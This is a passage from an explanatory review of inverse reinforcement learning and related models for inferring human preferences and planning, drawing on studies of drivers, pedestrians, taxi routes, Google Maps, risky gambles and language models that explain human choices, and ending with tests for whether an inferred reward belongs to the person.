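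Jarrett and colleagues apply the framework to a decision maker who maximises her expected return minus three penalties. These are for departing from a habitual way of acting, a default picture of how the world works, and a default way of updating beliefs. The analyst can estimate the weight of each penalty. The smaller the penalty for departing from habit, the more a doctor adapts her routine to the patient's condition.

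They describe fitting such a model as a projection, meaning the result is the version of the doctor's behaviour that the chosen parameters can express. If those parameters leave out what is really peculiar about her, such as ordering fewer scans late on Fridays, the estimates of the other parameters will shift to account for it.

### Drivers who do not notice the ice

Banerjee and colleagues propose attention-aware inverse planning, which reverses the usual approach by taking the reward as known and inferring what the person tends to overlook. Researchers did something similar in the study of tennis servers, where they took the obvious reward for winning as given and inferred the servers' beliefs.

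The method assumes that a driver plans using only some of the objects in front of her. If C is the set of objects she notices, the probability that she plans with that set is

$$P(C)\propto \exp\Big(V_C-|C|+\sum_i\lambda_i\,n_i(C)\Big)$$

Here V_C is the return she would actually get by planning as if only the objects in C existed, and |C| is the number of those objects, each of which takes some mental effort. The term nᵢ(C) counts the objects of type i, such as patches of ice, and λᵢ is her bias towards noticing them. Suppose λ for ice is −10. If noticing a patch would raise her return by 8, the exponent changes by 8 − 1 − 10 = −3, so she notices it only about 5 per cent of the time. If the patch is next to a parked car and noticing it would raise her return by 40, she almost always notices it.

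Banerjee and colleagues first simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on a small grid and tried to recover the biases from 125 journeys each. They recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but those about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that nearly every driver notices one, so a bias about parked cars has little effect on behaviour.

They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain the behavior of a driver who tends to overlook ice by assuming that he likes it. They gave the IRL model the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between two cones. It could also adjust the driver's noise and discount factor. The best version still fitted poorly. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often, while the fitted model crossed only one of them, drove more erratically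 and sometimes failed to reach its destination. A wrong planning model can therefore produce a detectably bad fit, as long as the analyst has not made the reward flexible enough to compensate for the error.

Banerjee and colleagues recovered the biases of 215 artificial drivers, each from 12 minutes of driving, in a more realistic simulator with traffic scenes recorded on real roads. They have not yet applied the method to human drivers. That would be harder, because a person's reward is not known in advance and she may notice new things during a journey, whereas in the model, what she notices is fixed from the start.

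### People who are still learning what they like

Most planning models also assume that a person knows what she likes. Someone new to a film service may watch every genre before she discovers that she prefers thrillers, and an algorithm that assumes her early choices reflect settled preferences will misjudge her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences under two assumptions about how she learns.

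One assumption is that the person is a no-regret learner, which means that her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying her best option by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can be sure of recovering how much she likes the other options. If she ends up watching almost nothing but thrillers, an observer cannot tell from her viewing record whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

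Under the other assumption, she keeps choosing by the softmax rule while her estimates of her own rewards approach the truth. The observer can then learn from her lasting inconsistency. Suppose she eventually watches 60 per cent thrillers, 30 per cent comedies and 10 per cent dramas. With the noise set to 1, a thriller is worth log(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more to her than a comedy. If she began by watching ten of each, the same calculation gives only 0.39 after 60 films in total, but 0.68 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging works in general once the observer fixes the sum of the rewards. If her choices also affect her later situation, the averaging recovers the total value of each action, not its immediate reward.

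Whether an observer can fully recover a learner's preferences depends on which of two idealised ways of learning the learner follows. In both cases, the observer must also assume that the learner's tastes stay the same while her knowledge of them improves. A viewer who discovers that she already likes thrillers could leave the same viewing record as one who gradually comes to like them.

### How far ahead pedestrians and drivers look

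Standard AIRL assumes that people take account of the whole future. Psychological research suggests that they look only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance varies with the situation, for example shrinking under time pressure. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used people's behaviour in two computer games to jointly estimate a reward and how far ahead people looked.

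In the first game, 52 people crossed a series of roads within 30 seconds, moving in any of four directions or standing still. In the second, 47 people overtook traffic on a three-lane motorway by steering, accelerating, braking or doing nothing. The data for the second game came from an earlier study. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person and tested it on road layouts or traffic scenarios left out of the fitting.

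Their model, State-Conditional AIRL or SC-AIRL, has three parts:

- One reward network, which all the policies share.
- Four policies with different planning depths. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps for drivers, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Training adds up the rewards over that many steps and uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of everything later.
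- A router, which looks at the current situation and decides how much weight each policy gets.

If p(h | s) is the weight that the router gives to depth h in state s, the model's prediction is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_h p(h\mid s)\,\pi^h(a\mid s)$$

The researchers first trained the reward and the four policies, with equal weights. They then froze the reward and policies and adjusted the router to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible. In the table, rollout error is the average difference between how often the model and the person took each action, in percentage points.

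| Model | Pedestrians: one-step accuracy | Pedestrians: rollout error | Drivers: one-step accuracy | Drivers: rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 6.6 | 0.629 | 3.1 |
| One depth only | 0.610 | 3.7 | 0.654 | 3.4 |
| Weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 4.5 | 0.675 | 2.8 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 3.3 | 0.718 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 2.4 | 0.794 | 2.3 |

SC-AIRL was the most accurate of the models that learn a reward, but behaviour cloning predicted the next action better in both games. Drivers did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the test situations, so a rule that always predicts "do nothing" would match behaviour cloning and beat SC-AIRL on the drivers' data.

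SC-AIRL was slightly better than cloning at matching pedestrians' success rates. Its success rate differed from each pedestrian's by 17.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.0 for cloning and 28.0 for standard AIRL. But each pedestrian had only eight test episodes, so even a perfect model would have differed by about 12 points by chance. Kim and colleagues do not use this measure to rank the models.

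### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Standard AIRL's predictions were far too confident. It ranked a pedestrian's actual next action first 55 per cent of the time, but when it was wrong, it sometimes gave the actual action almost no probability. Its average log-probability for the actual action was therefore −15.7, compared with −1.6 for SC-AIRL and −0.9 for cloning. Averaging several policies corrects this overconfidence whatever the policies represent, because an action with almost no probability under one policy may be quite likely under another.

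Kim and colleagues checked how much the router adds by giving the drivers' four policies equal weights in every situation. In one of their training runs, accuracy was 0.624 for standard AIRL, 0.688 with equal weights and 0.720 with the router. Two thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on varying foresight with the situation. The comparison models do not include an average of four policies with the same depth, which would show how much of the improvement depends on using different depths.

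The router could improve predictions even if the person's foresight never changes, by learning which of four policies suits each situation. The researchers fitted it directly to people's actions, as in behaviour cloning. For drivers, it has 1,572 parameters, nearly as many as the entire cloned policy (1,605), so it is large enough to learn this.

A more basic difficulty is what "depth" means. On a dry morning with a 60 per cent chance of rain, a commuter who works through every possible evening values cycling at −0.63. A commuter who considers only the morning ride, but knows from experience that such evenings are worth −1.81 on average, gets the same value: 1 + 0.9 × (−1.81) = −0.63. In general, the rewards over the next h steps plus an accurate estimate of everything later add up to the same expected total for every h. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. If the critics were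 perfect, all four depths would on average give the same training signal. Depth affects the policies because the critics are imperfect, so it measures how much training relied on the rewards themselves rather than on the critic's estimates.

People may plan in a similar way, like a chess player who calculates a few moves and then judges the position by experience. The four policies also behaved differently from one another. In one training run, the policy with a depth of 12 crashed in 87 per cent of episodes when driving on its own, and the policy with a depth of 24 crashed in 78 per cent. But a depth of 12 does not mean that the driver ignores everything beyond 2.4 seconds, and Kim and colleagues describe the measure only as a proxy for foresight.

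The new planning model did not change the inferred reward much. For the average driver, the rewards from SC-AIRL and standard AIRL had a correlation of 0.86, about the same as between two runs of either method. For pedestrians, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.80 between runs of SC-AIRL and 0.85 between runs of standard AIRL.

The researchers divided the pedestrians' situations into ten types, according to the person's position and how close the cars were. The reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still in all ten, although people stood still more often in six of them. This mismatch may show only that training fell short of the ideal, rather than that pedestrians want to go but wait because they plan ahead. SC-AIRL has no shaping term, so an ideal discriminator would produce the log-policy reward, which is highest for whatever people do most often. The researchers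 also added the game's own rewards and penalties at the end of each episode, so the policies were optimised partly for rewards that nobody had inferred.

### Anxiety, impulsivity and inferred depth

If the inferred depth reflects something real about a person, it might be related to their personality. Kim and colleagues used participants' questionnaire answers to test two such relationships. They compared anxiety with depth variability, which is how much a person's inferred depth changes from one situation to another. They also compared motor impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking, with depth shift, which is a person's average depth near a vehicle minus their average depth in safer situations. The table gives the correlations, with p-values in brackets.

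| Comparison | No controls | Controlling for game score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians: depth variability and anxiety | −0.30 (0.033) | −0.23 (0.108) |
| Pedestrians: depth shift and impulsivity | −0.18 (0.214) | −0.25 (0.080) |
| Drivers: depth shift and impulsivity | 0.29 (0.048) | 0.42 (0.003) |

The link with anxiety weakened once the researchers controlled for how well people played, and it also depended on how long they trained the router. In one run, they stopped training when predictions for a separate validation set stopped improving. This router predicted the test actions slightly better than the one behind the main results (0.650 against 0.646), but its depth variability was almost uncorrelated with anxiety (−0.002). After much longer training in the same run, the correlation was −0.30. Longer training makes the inferred depth vary more, so there is more variation that can correlate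 with other measures. An analyst who chose the router by how well it predicted actions would still have found no link with anxiety.

The drivers' result became stronger when the researchers controlled for score, but fell to 0.23 (p = 0.121) when they controlled instead for the risk and difficulty of the situations each driver met. With all of these controls, it was 0.44 (p = 0.002). The result also lost statistical significance when they controlled for simple facts about behaviour, such as how often a driver braked near other cars, unless they also controlled for score.

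Near a vehicle, the model gave more weight to shallow policies for pedestrians and to deep ones for drivers. Both shifts were larger in more impulsive people, so the effect of impulsivity had opposite signs in the two games. Kim and colleagues therefore describe impulsive people as shifting further in the usual direction. This description fits both games, but it means that impulsive drivers appear to look further ahead than others when they get close to a car, which one would not expect of people who act without thinking.

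The drivers' depth shift is also hard to reproduce. When the researchers retrained the model on the same data from a different random start, the agreement between runs was only 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect. A driver who seems to look unusually far ahead in one run may seem ordinary in the next. The researchers averaged three runs before calculating the correlations, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The pedestrians' depth shift was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.75 between two runs that used a longer-trained router. However, its link with impulsivity was not significant in the main analysis.

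### More explanation or more freedom to fit

The model of Alice's procrastination adds one number to the standard planning model, for hyperbolic discounting. It predicts that Alice will repeatedly put off tedious work of any kind and finish it just before a deadline, which anyone can check. SC-AIRL adds a router with over a thousand parameters, which can assign almost any depth to almost any situation, so a good fit is weaker evidence that people's foresight really varies in that way. With no restrictions on the planner, the analyst cannot tell from behavior which of Armstrong and Mindermann's three pairs is correct.

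Predictive accuracy is often a poor guide to how people plan, even when the models are simple. Kim and colleagues cite the Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues, in which a model that looked ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one that looked ahead without limit. Drivers might plan only ten steps ahead, or they might seldom face a choice where planning further would make a difference.

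Independent evidence about planning would be more informative. Kim and colleagues suggest putting the same person under time pressure, which earlier research has linked to shallower planning. If the inferred planning depth fell as time pressure increased while the inferred reward stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model had separated what the person wants from how far ahead she looks. If both changed, the analyst would still not know whether time pressure had changed her planning or her priorities.

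## Whether interpretability costs predictive accuracy

In both of the road games that Kim and colleagues studied, behaviour cloning predicted people's next action better than any model that learned a reward. It is tempting to see the difference as the price of an explanation. But people who speak of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy may have any of three choices in mind:

- between a simple reward, such as a weighted sum of minutes and dollars, and a flexible one, such as a neural network;
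- between a reward with a planning model and an unrestricted policy;
- between a surrogate and the complex model it imitates.

An analyst can make these choices separately. Deep IRL learns a reward that nobody can read, but its predictions must still follow from that reward under an assumed way of planning. A cloned policy contains no reward, yet it may be as easy to read as the table of the commuter's choices. In the road games, the cloned policies and the rewards were all neural networks, so cloning's lead there measures the accuracy lost by assuming a reward and a planning model, rather than by making the model readable.

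### How a restriction can improve predictions

A simple model cannot predict better than a flexible one that includes it as a special case when data are unlimited, but it often does when data are limited, because the flexible model also fits random variation in its sample. Statisticians call this the bias–variance trade-off.

Suppose an observer wants to estimate how often the commuter cycles at each of 20 forecast levels, and has records of 100 mornings, five at each level. A cloned table estimates each level separately. If she cycles about half the time, the squared error of each estimate averages 0.25/5 = 0.05. A logit with two parameters, an intercept and a weight on the forecast, pools all the mornings, so chance contributes only about 2 × 0.25/100 = 0.005 to its squared error. If its curve also has the wrong shape and is off by ten percentage points at every level, that adds 0.1² =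 0.01. The logit's total error is then 0.015, less than a third of the table's. With 2,000 mornings, the table's error falls to 0.0025, while the logit's stays just above 0.01. The table becomes more accurate than the logit at about 450 mornings.

In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) point out that psychology has had small data sets since it began and has therefore concentrated on simple models. They expect complicated models to predict better as data sets grow, and think psychologists will have to become more comfortable with complexity.

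### Taxi routes in Shanghai

In *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, Zhao and Liang (2022) ran an early test of deep IRL on drivers' routes and varied the amount of data. They used GPS records of taxis over six days in April 2015, in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links averaging about 200 metres long. They kept only trips of at least 15 links, because about 80 per cent of shorter trips took the shortest path and the models barely differed on them. This left 24,470 trips to 664 destinations.

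They compared six models:

- The path size logit applies the softmax rule to the five shortest routes for a trip, using a weighted sum of features and a correction for routes that overlap.
- A neural version of it replaces the weighted sum with a network but keeps the same features and the same five routes.
- The recursive logit combines a linear reward for each link with planning by the soft Bellman equation.
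- Behaviour cloning, GAIL and adversarial IRL each train a neural network to choose one of eight directions at every link.

Each model learned from 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips and then generated whole routes for other trips. The three neural methods that work link by link beat the logits, and adversarial IRL did best on every measure. With 10,000 training trips, turning one of its routes into the real one took about 23 changes for every 100 links. Adversarial IRL also gave higher probabilities to the turns drivers made than cloning did, although cloning maximises those probabilities on its training data.

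Zhao and Liang then tested the models on trips to destinations that did not appear in the training data. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, cloning did much worse than most of the other models, but with 10,000 it was about as accurate as adversarial IRL. Adversarial IRL beat the logits with only 100 trips and improved little beyond 1,000. The logits barely improved with more data, which suggests that their form soon limited what they could learn.

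The logits' poor predictions may not be due to their linear reward, because the models also differed in other ways. For example, the deep model's reward for a link depended on the driver's destination, while the recursive logit's did not. The path size logit and its neural version used the same features and candidate routes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the linear form, and their accuracy was similar. A neural network might still have helped with richer features or more than five candidate routes.

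The comparison with cloning is also only an indirect test of the reward's predictive value. Zhao and Liang credit the reward for adversarial IRL's advantage because they consider a reward more fundamental and more generalisable than a policy. But adversarial IRL predicted routes with its trained policy network, which had the same design as the cloned one, rather than by planning afresh from its reward. Its policy was trained on randomly chosen practice trips with feedback on the result, whereas the cloned policy was trained only to imitate recorded turns. Practice cannot fully explain the advantage, because GAIL's policy was also trained on practice trips and did worse.

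Accuracy also came partly from features that make the reward harder to interpret. Standard adversarial IRL tended to produce routes that went in circles. Zhao and Liang solved this by giving the networks the length, turns and road types of the shortest path from the current link to the destination. Without these features, the number of changes per 100 links rose from 23 to 83. A SHAP analysis of the reward found that the remaining distance was by far the most important feature. But a bonus for getting closer to the destination has the same form as reward shaping, with the remaining distance as the potential. The reward therefore includes some of the planning, and its largest component may describe how drivers reach a destination more than what they like about the journey. The other findings are easier to accept as preferences. Drivers favoured main roads and disliked turns, especially left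 turns, which usually involve a longer wait in Shanghai.

### Where copying wins

Copying is commonly expected to be more accurate for one-step predictions when data are plentiful, and reward learning to be more accurate on rollouts, with scarce data and in transfer tests. In five comparisons on human behaviour, the more accurate approach was as follows.

| Behaviour | Next action | Whole sequence |
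|---|---|---|
| Taxi routes in Pittsburgh | Reward learning | Reward learning |
| Taxi routes in Shanghai | Reward learning | Reward learning |
| Days in Singapore | – | Reward learning |
| Pedestrian game | Copying | Copying for action frequencies, reward learning for success rates |
| Driving game | Copying | Nearly equal for action frequencies, reward learning for how often the player passed every car |

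The rollout results mostly match the expectation, although reward learning's advantage in the two games was small. The one-step accuracy results match it less well. Copying was less accurate than reward learning on both sets of taxi routes, although the copying model in Pittsburgh was only a table of past turns. Copying was more accurate in the games, where each pedestrian's model learned from just 32 road layouts.

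The total number of recorded choices may matter less than the number for each distinct situation. A player in a short game with five actions repeatedly faces similar situations. City route data contain far fewer records per situation, because the correct turn at a junction depends on the destination.

The Shanghai test supports the expectation about scarce data, but the evidence on transfer is thin. New destinations on a familiar road network are only a mild change. Zhao and Liang also closed a road in their model, and adversarial IRL produced sensible detours, but they had no records of how drivers would have responded. A reward should be most useful for predicting the effects of real interventions and for transfer between networks, but Tran and colleagues, who reviewed travel research up to August 2026, find limited evidence on either.

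### One number for every road

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) had a practical reason to learn a reward. A cloned policy needs a probability for every turn on the way to every destination. On a map with 200 million road segments, a table of these probabilities would need about 200 million times as many entries as a table of rewards. Google can calculate the reward for each segment once, store it, and use a standard search to find the best route for each request. The researchers did not include behaviour cloning in their comparison.

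The well-known gain of 16 to 24 per cent is relative. For driving worldwide, the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the traveller's own rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 42.8 per cent is for routes chosen using Google's estimates of travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers.

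The researchers also compared simple and flexible rewards in nine metropolitan areas. These are the results for driving.

| Reward | Exact matches | Overlap with the real route |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 65.7% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| Linear | 45.5% | 69.7% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% |
| One number per road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% |
| Neural network and one number per segment | 50.3% | 70.9% |

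Replacing the linear reward with a neural network raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, although it increased the worldwide model from 3,900 parameters to 144,000. Giving each road segment its own parameter raised accuracy by nearly four points, and these parameters make up almost all of the model's 360 million. The assumption about planning mattered less. With the most flexible reward, accuracy differed by at most half a point among three ways of planning with random choices.

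A reader could look up the number for any street, so this reward is readable in one sense. But like the separate terms for road segments in the Pittsburgh model, it does not show why travellers favour or avoid a street. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which never closes. The model learned a large positive number for that segment, which cancelled the error and did not reflect any special preference among drivers. Barnes and colleagues found that the segment numbers tend to reveal data faults like this one, which is useful to map makers but explains little about travellers.

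These numbers are the most accurate part of the reward, but they cannot help predict the effect of building a new road, whereas a weight on minutes can. Rewards learned in one region also lost accuracy when the researchers applied them in others. The researchers take this as evidence of local preferences, though local errors in the map could contribute.

The data also limit the explanation. All the trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some matches may reflect their willingness to follow the app's directions.

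### What a surrogate gives up

A surrogate usually predicts less accurately than the model it imitates, but the one in the Singapore study, *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025), predicted better than a logit trained directly on people's choices. Reichman and colleagues describe a similar result by Ger and colleagues (2024), who set the parameters of a readable model of learning with a recurrent neural network, a type of network that keeps a running summary of past choices. The readable model then predicted better than comparable models built from theory alone. An analyst who needs a readable model may therefore gain accuracy by training an opaque one first.

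In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises a different objection to surrogates. She argues that a surrogate must differ from the original model somewhere, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Readers can't easily tell where. She recommends fitting an interpretable model from the start, and calls it a myth that doing so must reduce accuracy.

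### A readable model may exist but be hard to find

Rudin's case is strongest for data whose features already mean something, such as a person's age or the price of a car. With such data, she argues, simple and complicated models often predict about equally well once the analyst has prepared the features carefully. She reasons that when outcomes are noisy, many different models come close to the best possible accuracy, so at least one of them is likely to be readable. A readable model also lets the analyst find and correct mistakes in the data, which can make the model more accurate.

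The small gain from a neural network in Google Maps is consistent with this, as is the museum study by Rusu and Praturu, in which a reward with 15 parameters beat a network with 1,601 on a few visits. But either the features must already capture the combinations that matter or the readable model must be able to represent them. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that linear maximum entropy IRL could not capture the reward well on the Objectworld grid, where the true reward depends on being near two colours at once, and that the deep version came much closer.

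Reichman and colleagues suggest that even if an accurate and readable model exists, finding it may take too much computation. They distinguish between proper learning, where the model learned from examples must have a specified form, such as a short psychological rule, and improper learning, where any model that predicts accurately will do.

Their example is a person who accepts or rejects an option, such as a car, according to a list of yes-or-no features. Let zᵢ be 1 if the car has feature i and 0 if it does not. The person accepts the car if

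$$a_1z_1+a_2z_2+\dots+a_dz_d\ge b,\qquad a_i\in\{0,1\}$$

Each weight is 0 or 1, so the rule picks out the features that matter to her and requires at least b of them. For instance, she may want at least two of the following: an electric motor, a low price and five doors. Her weights for those features are 1, her weights for white paint and a tow bar are 0, and b is 2.

If the weights can be any real numbers, linear programming, a standard method, quickly finds a set that fits her choices. It might return 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 for the features she cares about, 0.05 for white paint and −0.02 for the tow bar, with a threshold of 1.5. This rule accepts exactly the same cars, but its weights suggest that she cares most about price and slightly prefers white paint, neither of which is true.

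Finding weights that are all 0 or 1 is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, though nobody has proved it. If it does, no method can find these weights for every possible set of choices in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, and an analyst could have an excellent predictor but no practical way to find the simple rule behind it.

The result concerns how much computation the search takes, so it does not contradict Rudin, who accepts that readable models can take a lot of computation to build. It also concerns the hardest cases. With 20 features, there are only about a million lists of weights, and a computer can try them all. Even with 100 features, there are only 161,700 ways to choose the three that matter, and a rule that someone follows while shopping for a car is probably about that short. Linear programming, meanwhile, requires a set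 of weights that fits the choices perfectly, and such a set seldom exists for people's choices.

Economists would call both rules in the example readable, since both are weighted sums. The example therefore shows a gap between a more readable rule and a less readable one, not between an explanation and a neural network. Reichman and colleagues mention other obstacles that do apply to networks. It is NP-hard to decide whether a model of a given size can fit a set of data, and notoriously difficult to check that a network never predicts that a gamble becomes less attractive when its prize goes up. But computers can efficiently learn some familiar theories, such as exponential discounting.

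### A theory of gambles that matched a network

All three authors had taken part in a 2021 study led by Peterson, which offers evidence that a theory can predict choices as accurately as a neural network. The study analyzed people's choices between gambles, using the largest collection of such problems. The researchers started from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give too much weight to rare events.

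Peterson and colleagues built neural networks that had to obey the assumptions of a particular theory, and compared them with a network that was free to learn anything. The most successful theory, called a mixture of theories, gives a gamble with prizes xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ the value

$$V=\sum_i\Big[\sum_j\omega_j\,u_j(x_i)\Big]\Big[\sum_k\omega_k\,\pi_k(p_i)\Big]$$

Each uⱼ is a curve that turns money into value, and each πₖ is a curve that turns a probability into a decision weight. The numbers ω determine how much each curve counts and can change from one pair of gambles to the next, so a person may be very sensitive to losses in one problem and less so in another. Reichman and colleagues report that this model predicted choices as accurately as the unconstrained network did.

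*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.0113 for the more accurate theory and 0.0204 for a neural version of prospect theory. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 11 and 14 percentage points in the share of people choosing an option. A psychologist can plot the more accurate theory's curves, but the theory is not fully interpretable because a neural network selects which curves to use based on the whole problem. The study shows that loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context, but much of that dependence is encoded in the network, where it is hard to interpret.

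### Language models that predict and explain

Centaur (Binz et al., 2025) goes much further towards pure prediction. It is a large language model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour, and it predicts that behaviour better than specialised psychological models do. Critics such as Frank and Goodman (2025) argue that understanding the mind takes more than matching what people do. The log-policy reward is open to the same objection.

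Zhu and colleagues tried to get both an explanation and a prediction from the same language model. They used a fairly small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and the same collection of gambles, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. For each training problem, the model wrote 12 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a forecast of what share of people would choose each option. Each forecast scored 1 minus its error, so a forecast of 60 per cent scored 0.89 if 71 per cent of people chose the option. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring reasoning more likely. This reward measures forecast accuracy and is not an estimate of what people want.

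Writing explanations did not reduce accuracy. The model's mean squared error on the test problems was 0.0148 when it wrote explanations, 0.0144 after ordinary training without them, and 0.0155 after training by Centaur's method. These differences were not statistically significant. All three errors were higher than that of the mixture of theories, which had the advantage of receiving the prizes and probabilities as numbers instead of text.

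The researchers also checked whether the reasoning contributed to the forecasts. They gave it to the original Qwen model, which had received no training on gambles, and the error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. Reasoning from the model trained by Centaur's method did not help. This supports the critics, at least on this task, because it shows that a model can learn to predict people's choices without becoming able to produce a useful explanation of them. The improvement in the original model is harder to interpret. The researchers removed the final numbers from the reasoning, but some passages also stated a conclusion in words, which the original model may simply have converted back into a percentage.

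In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method produces high-quality explanations alongside strong predictions. The evidence for the quality of the explanations is weaker than the evidence for the predictions. Twenty volunteers, most of them academics, compared the reasoning before and after training and preferred the later version 61.5 per cent of the time. This shows that the explanations sounded more reasonable after training, but not that they were correct.

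A more revealing test used invented data in which choices depended only on how many outcomes each gamble had, with most people preferring the simpler one. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, scoring about 0.97 out of 1. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as it learned, but aversion to complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the psychological mechanisms they mentioned, and most of the others had played no part in the choices. The researchers suspect that the model repeated familiar ideas because it was prompted to explain human decisions. For real choices, its explanations mentioned expected value and risk aversion most often, and the researchers suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of behaviour. That suggestion calls for caution, because the model may have been repeating familiar ideas there too, and nobody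 knows what actually drove the choices.

Having to explain its predictions made a smaller language model, Gemma-2-2B, less accurate. Its error was 0.0526 when it had to reason first and 0.0162 when it did not. It failed to calculate and compare expected values in its reasoning, but could still learn to predict without doing so. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that this kind of training can produce a new theory. The training seems mainly to draw out ideas the model already contains, so a language model from before prospect theory would probably not have discovered that theory.

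### Using an opaque predictor to test a theory

A model that explains nothing can still show how much a readable theory has left to explain. Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), whose work Reichman and colleagues describe, use machine learning to measure the completeness of a theory:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here E is prediction error, the naive model is a crude guess such as "half of people choose each option", and the best model is the most accurate predictor available. If the errors are 0.09 for the guess, 0.03 for the theory and 0.02 for a neural network, the theory achieves 0.06/0.07, or about 86 per cent, of the network's reduction in error relative to the guess. Without the network, a theorist could not tell whether the theory's remaining error of 0.03 came from a flaw in the theory or from noise in people's choices.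 A better network would lower the 86 per cent figure.

The network can also help locate where the theory fails. Suppose 15 people choose between each pair of gambles, and for one pair the theory predicts that 60 per cent will choose the first option. Even if the theory is right, the observed share will typically differ from 60 per cent by about 13 percentage points, so the largest disagreements between theory and data will often be due to chance. A network trained on thousands of similar problems averages out much of this noise. If it predicts 75 per cent where the theory predicts 60, and does so whenever one option is a sure thing, the theorist has a pattern to explain.

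A cloned policy can do the same for an inferred reward. Suppose a clone of the commuter's behaviour predicts her choices as well as the inferred reward does from Monday to Thursday, but much better on Fridays, when she takes the bus whatever the forecast. The analyst can then look for a reason, and might learn that she goes for a drink after work. Adding "has plans for the evening" to the state would make the model more accurate and keep it readable. In the pedestrian game, cloning beat the best reward model by about four percentage points, so the reward and planning model likewise missed some regularity in people's behaviour. The gap does not show whether the fault lies in the reward, the pedestrian's beliefs or the assumptions about planning.

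Reichman and colleagues add that a theory with the right assumptions should reach the network's accuracy with less data, because it does not have to learn those assumptions from examples. How quickly a model improves with more data can therefore be evidence for the theory behind it, even when a network eventually matches its accuracy.

An inferred reward that matches the clone provides weaker evidence than one that falls short of it, because the log-policy reward would match the clone just as closely.

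## Testing whether an inferred reward belongs to the person

A log-policy reward fits a person's behaviour perfectly whatever the person wants, so a good fit cannot show that an inferred reward reflects anything in the person. Researchers have four other tests, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a known reward from simulated behaviour | The method is unreliable even when its assumptions hold | Whether real people fit the assumptions |
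| Training the model again | The reward depends on chance | Whether every run makes the same mistake |
| Comparing the reward with a measure not used in fitting | The reward misses the trait, or the measure is poor | Whether skill or habit explains the link |
| Predicting the response to a deliberate change | The reward, the planning model or the assumed beliefs are wrong | Which of the rewards that predict the same response is right |

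### Recovering a known reward

In a recovery test, a researcher chooses a reward, simulates someone pursuing it, and checks whether IRL can infer that reward from the simulated behaviour. The simulated person usually plans exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the test cannot detect errors in that assumption. A harder version would simulate a short-sighted person, fit the usual far-sighted model, and measure how much the inferred reward differs from the chosen one.

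Some recovery tests cover only part of a model. Kim and colleagues simulated as many episodes as each pedestrian had played and recovered the ranking of pedestrians by depth shift with a rank correlation of 0.90. But they kept the four policies fixed and refitted only the router, so the test could not detect errors in the policies or the reward.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as finding the reward. A common method is to train an agent on the learned reward and see how well it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how a wrong reward can pass this test. Suppose someone likes the park best, then the café, then the library, but the learned reward ranks the library above the café. An agent trained on either reward would go to the park. If the park closed, the agent trained on the learned reward would go to the library,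 the place she likes least. Rusu and Praturu reduced this risk in their simulations by also testing each reward after moving the objects.

### The distance between two rewards

Comparing rewards number by number does not work either, because shaping and scale can change every number without changing the best behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' measure, called EPIC, removes both. It first replaces each reward with

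$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. This adds the average reward available from the next state, subtracts the average available from the current one, and subtracts a constant. Any potential in the reward changes these averages too, and the changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, and converts it to a distance:

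$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.71 for unrelated ones.

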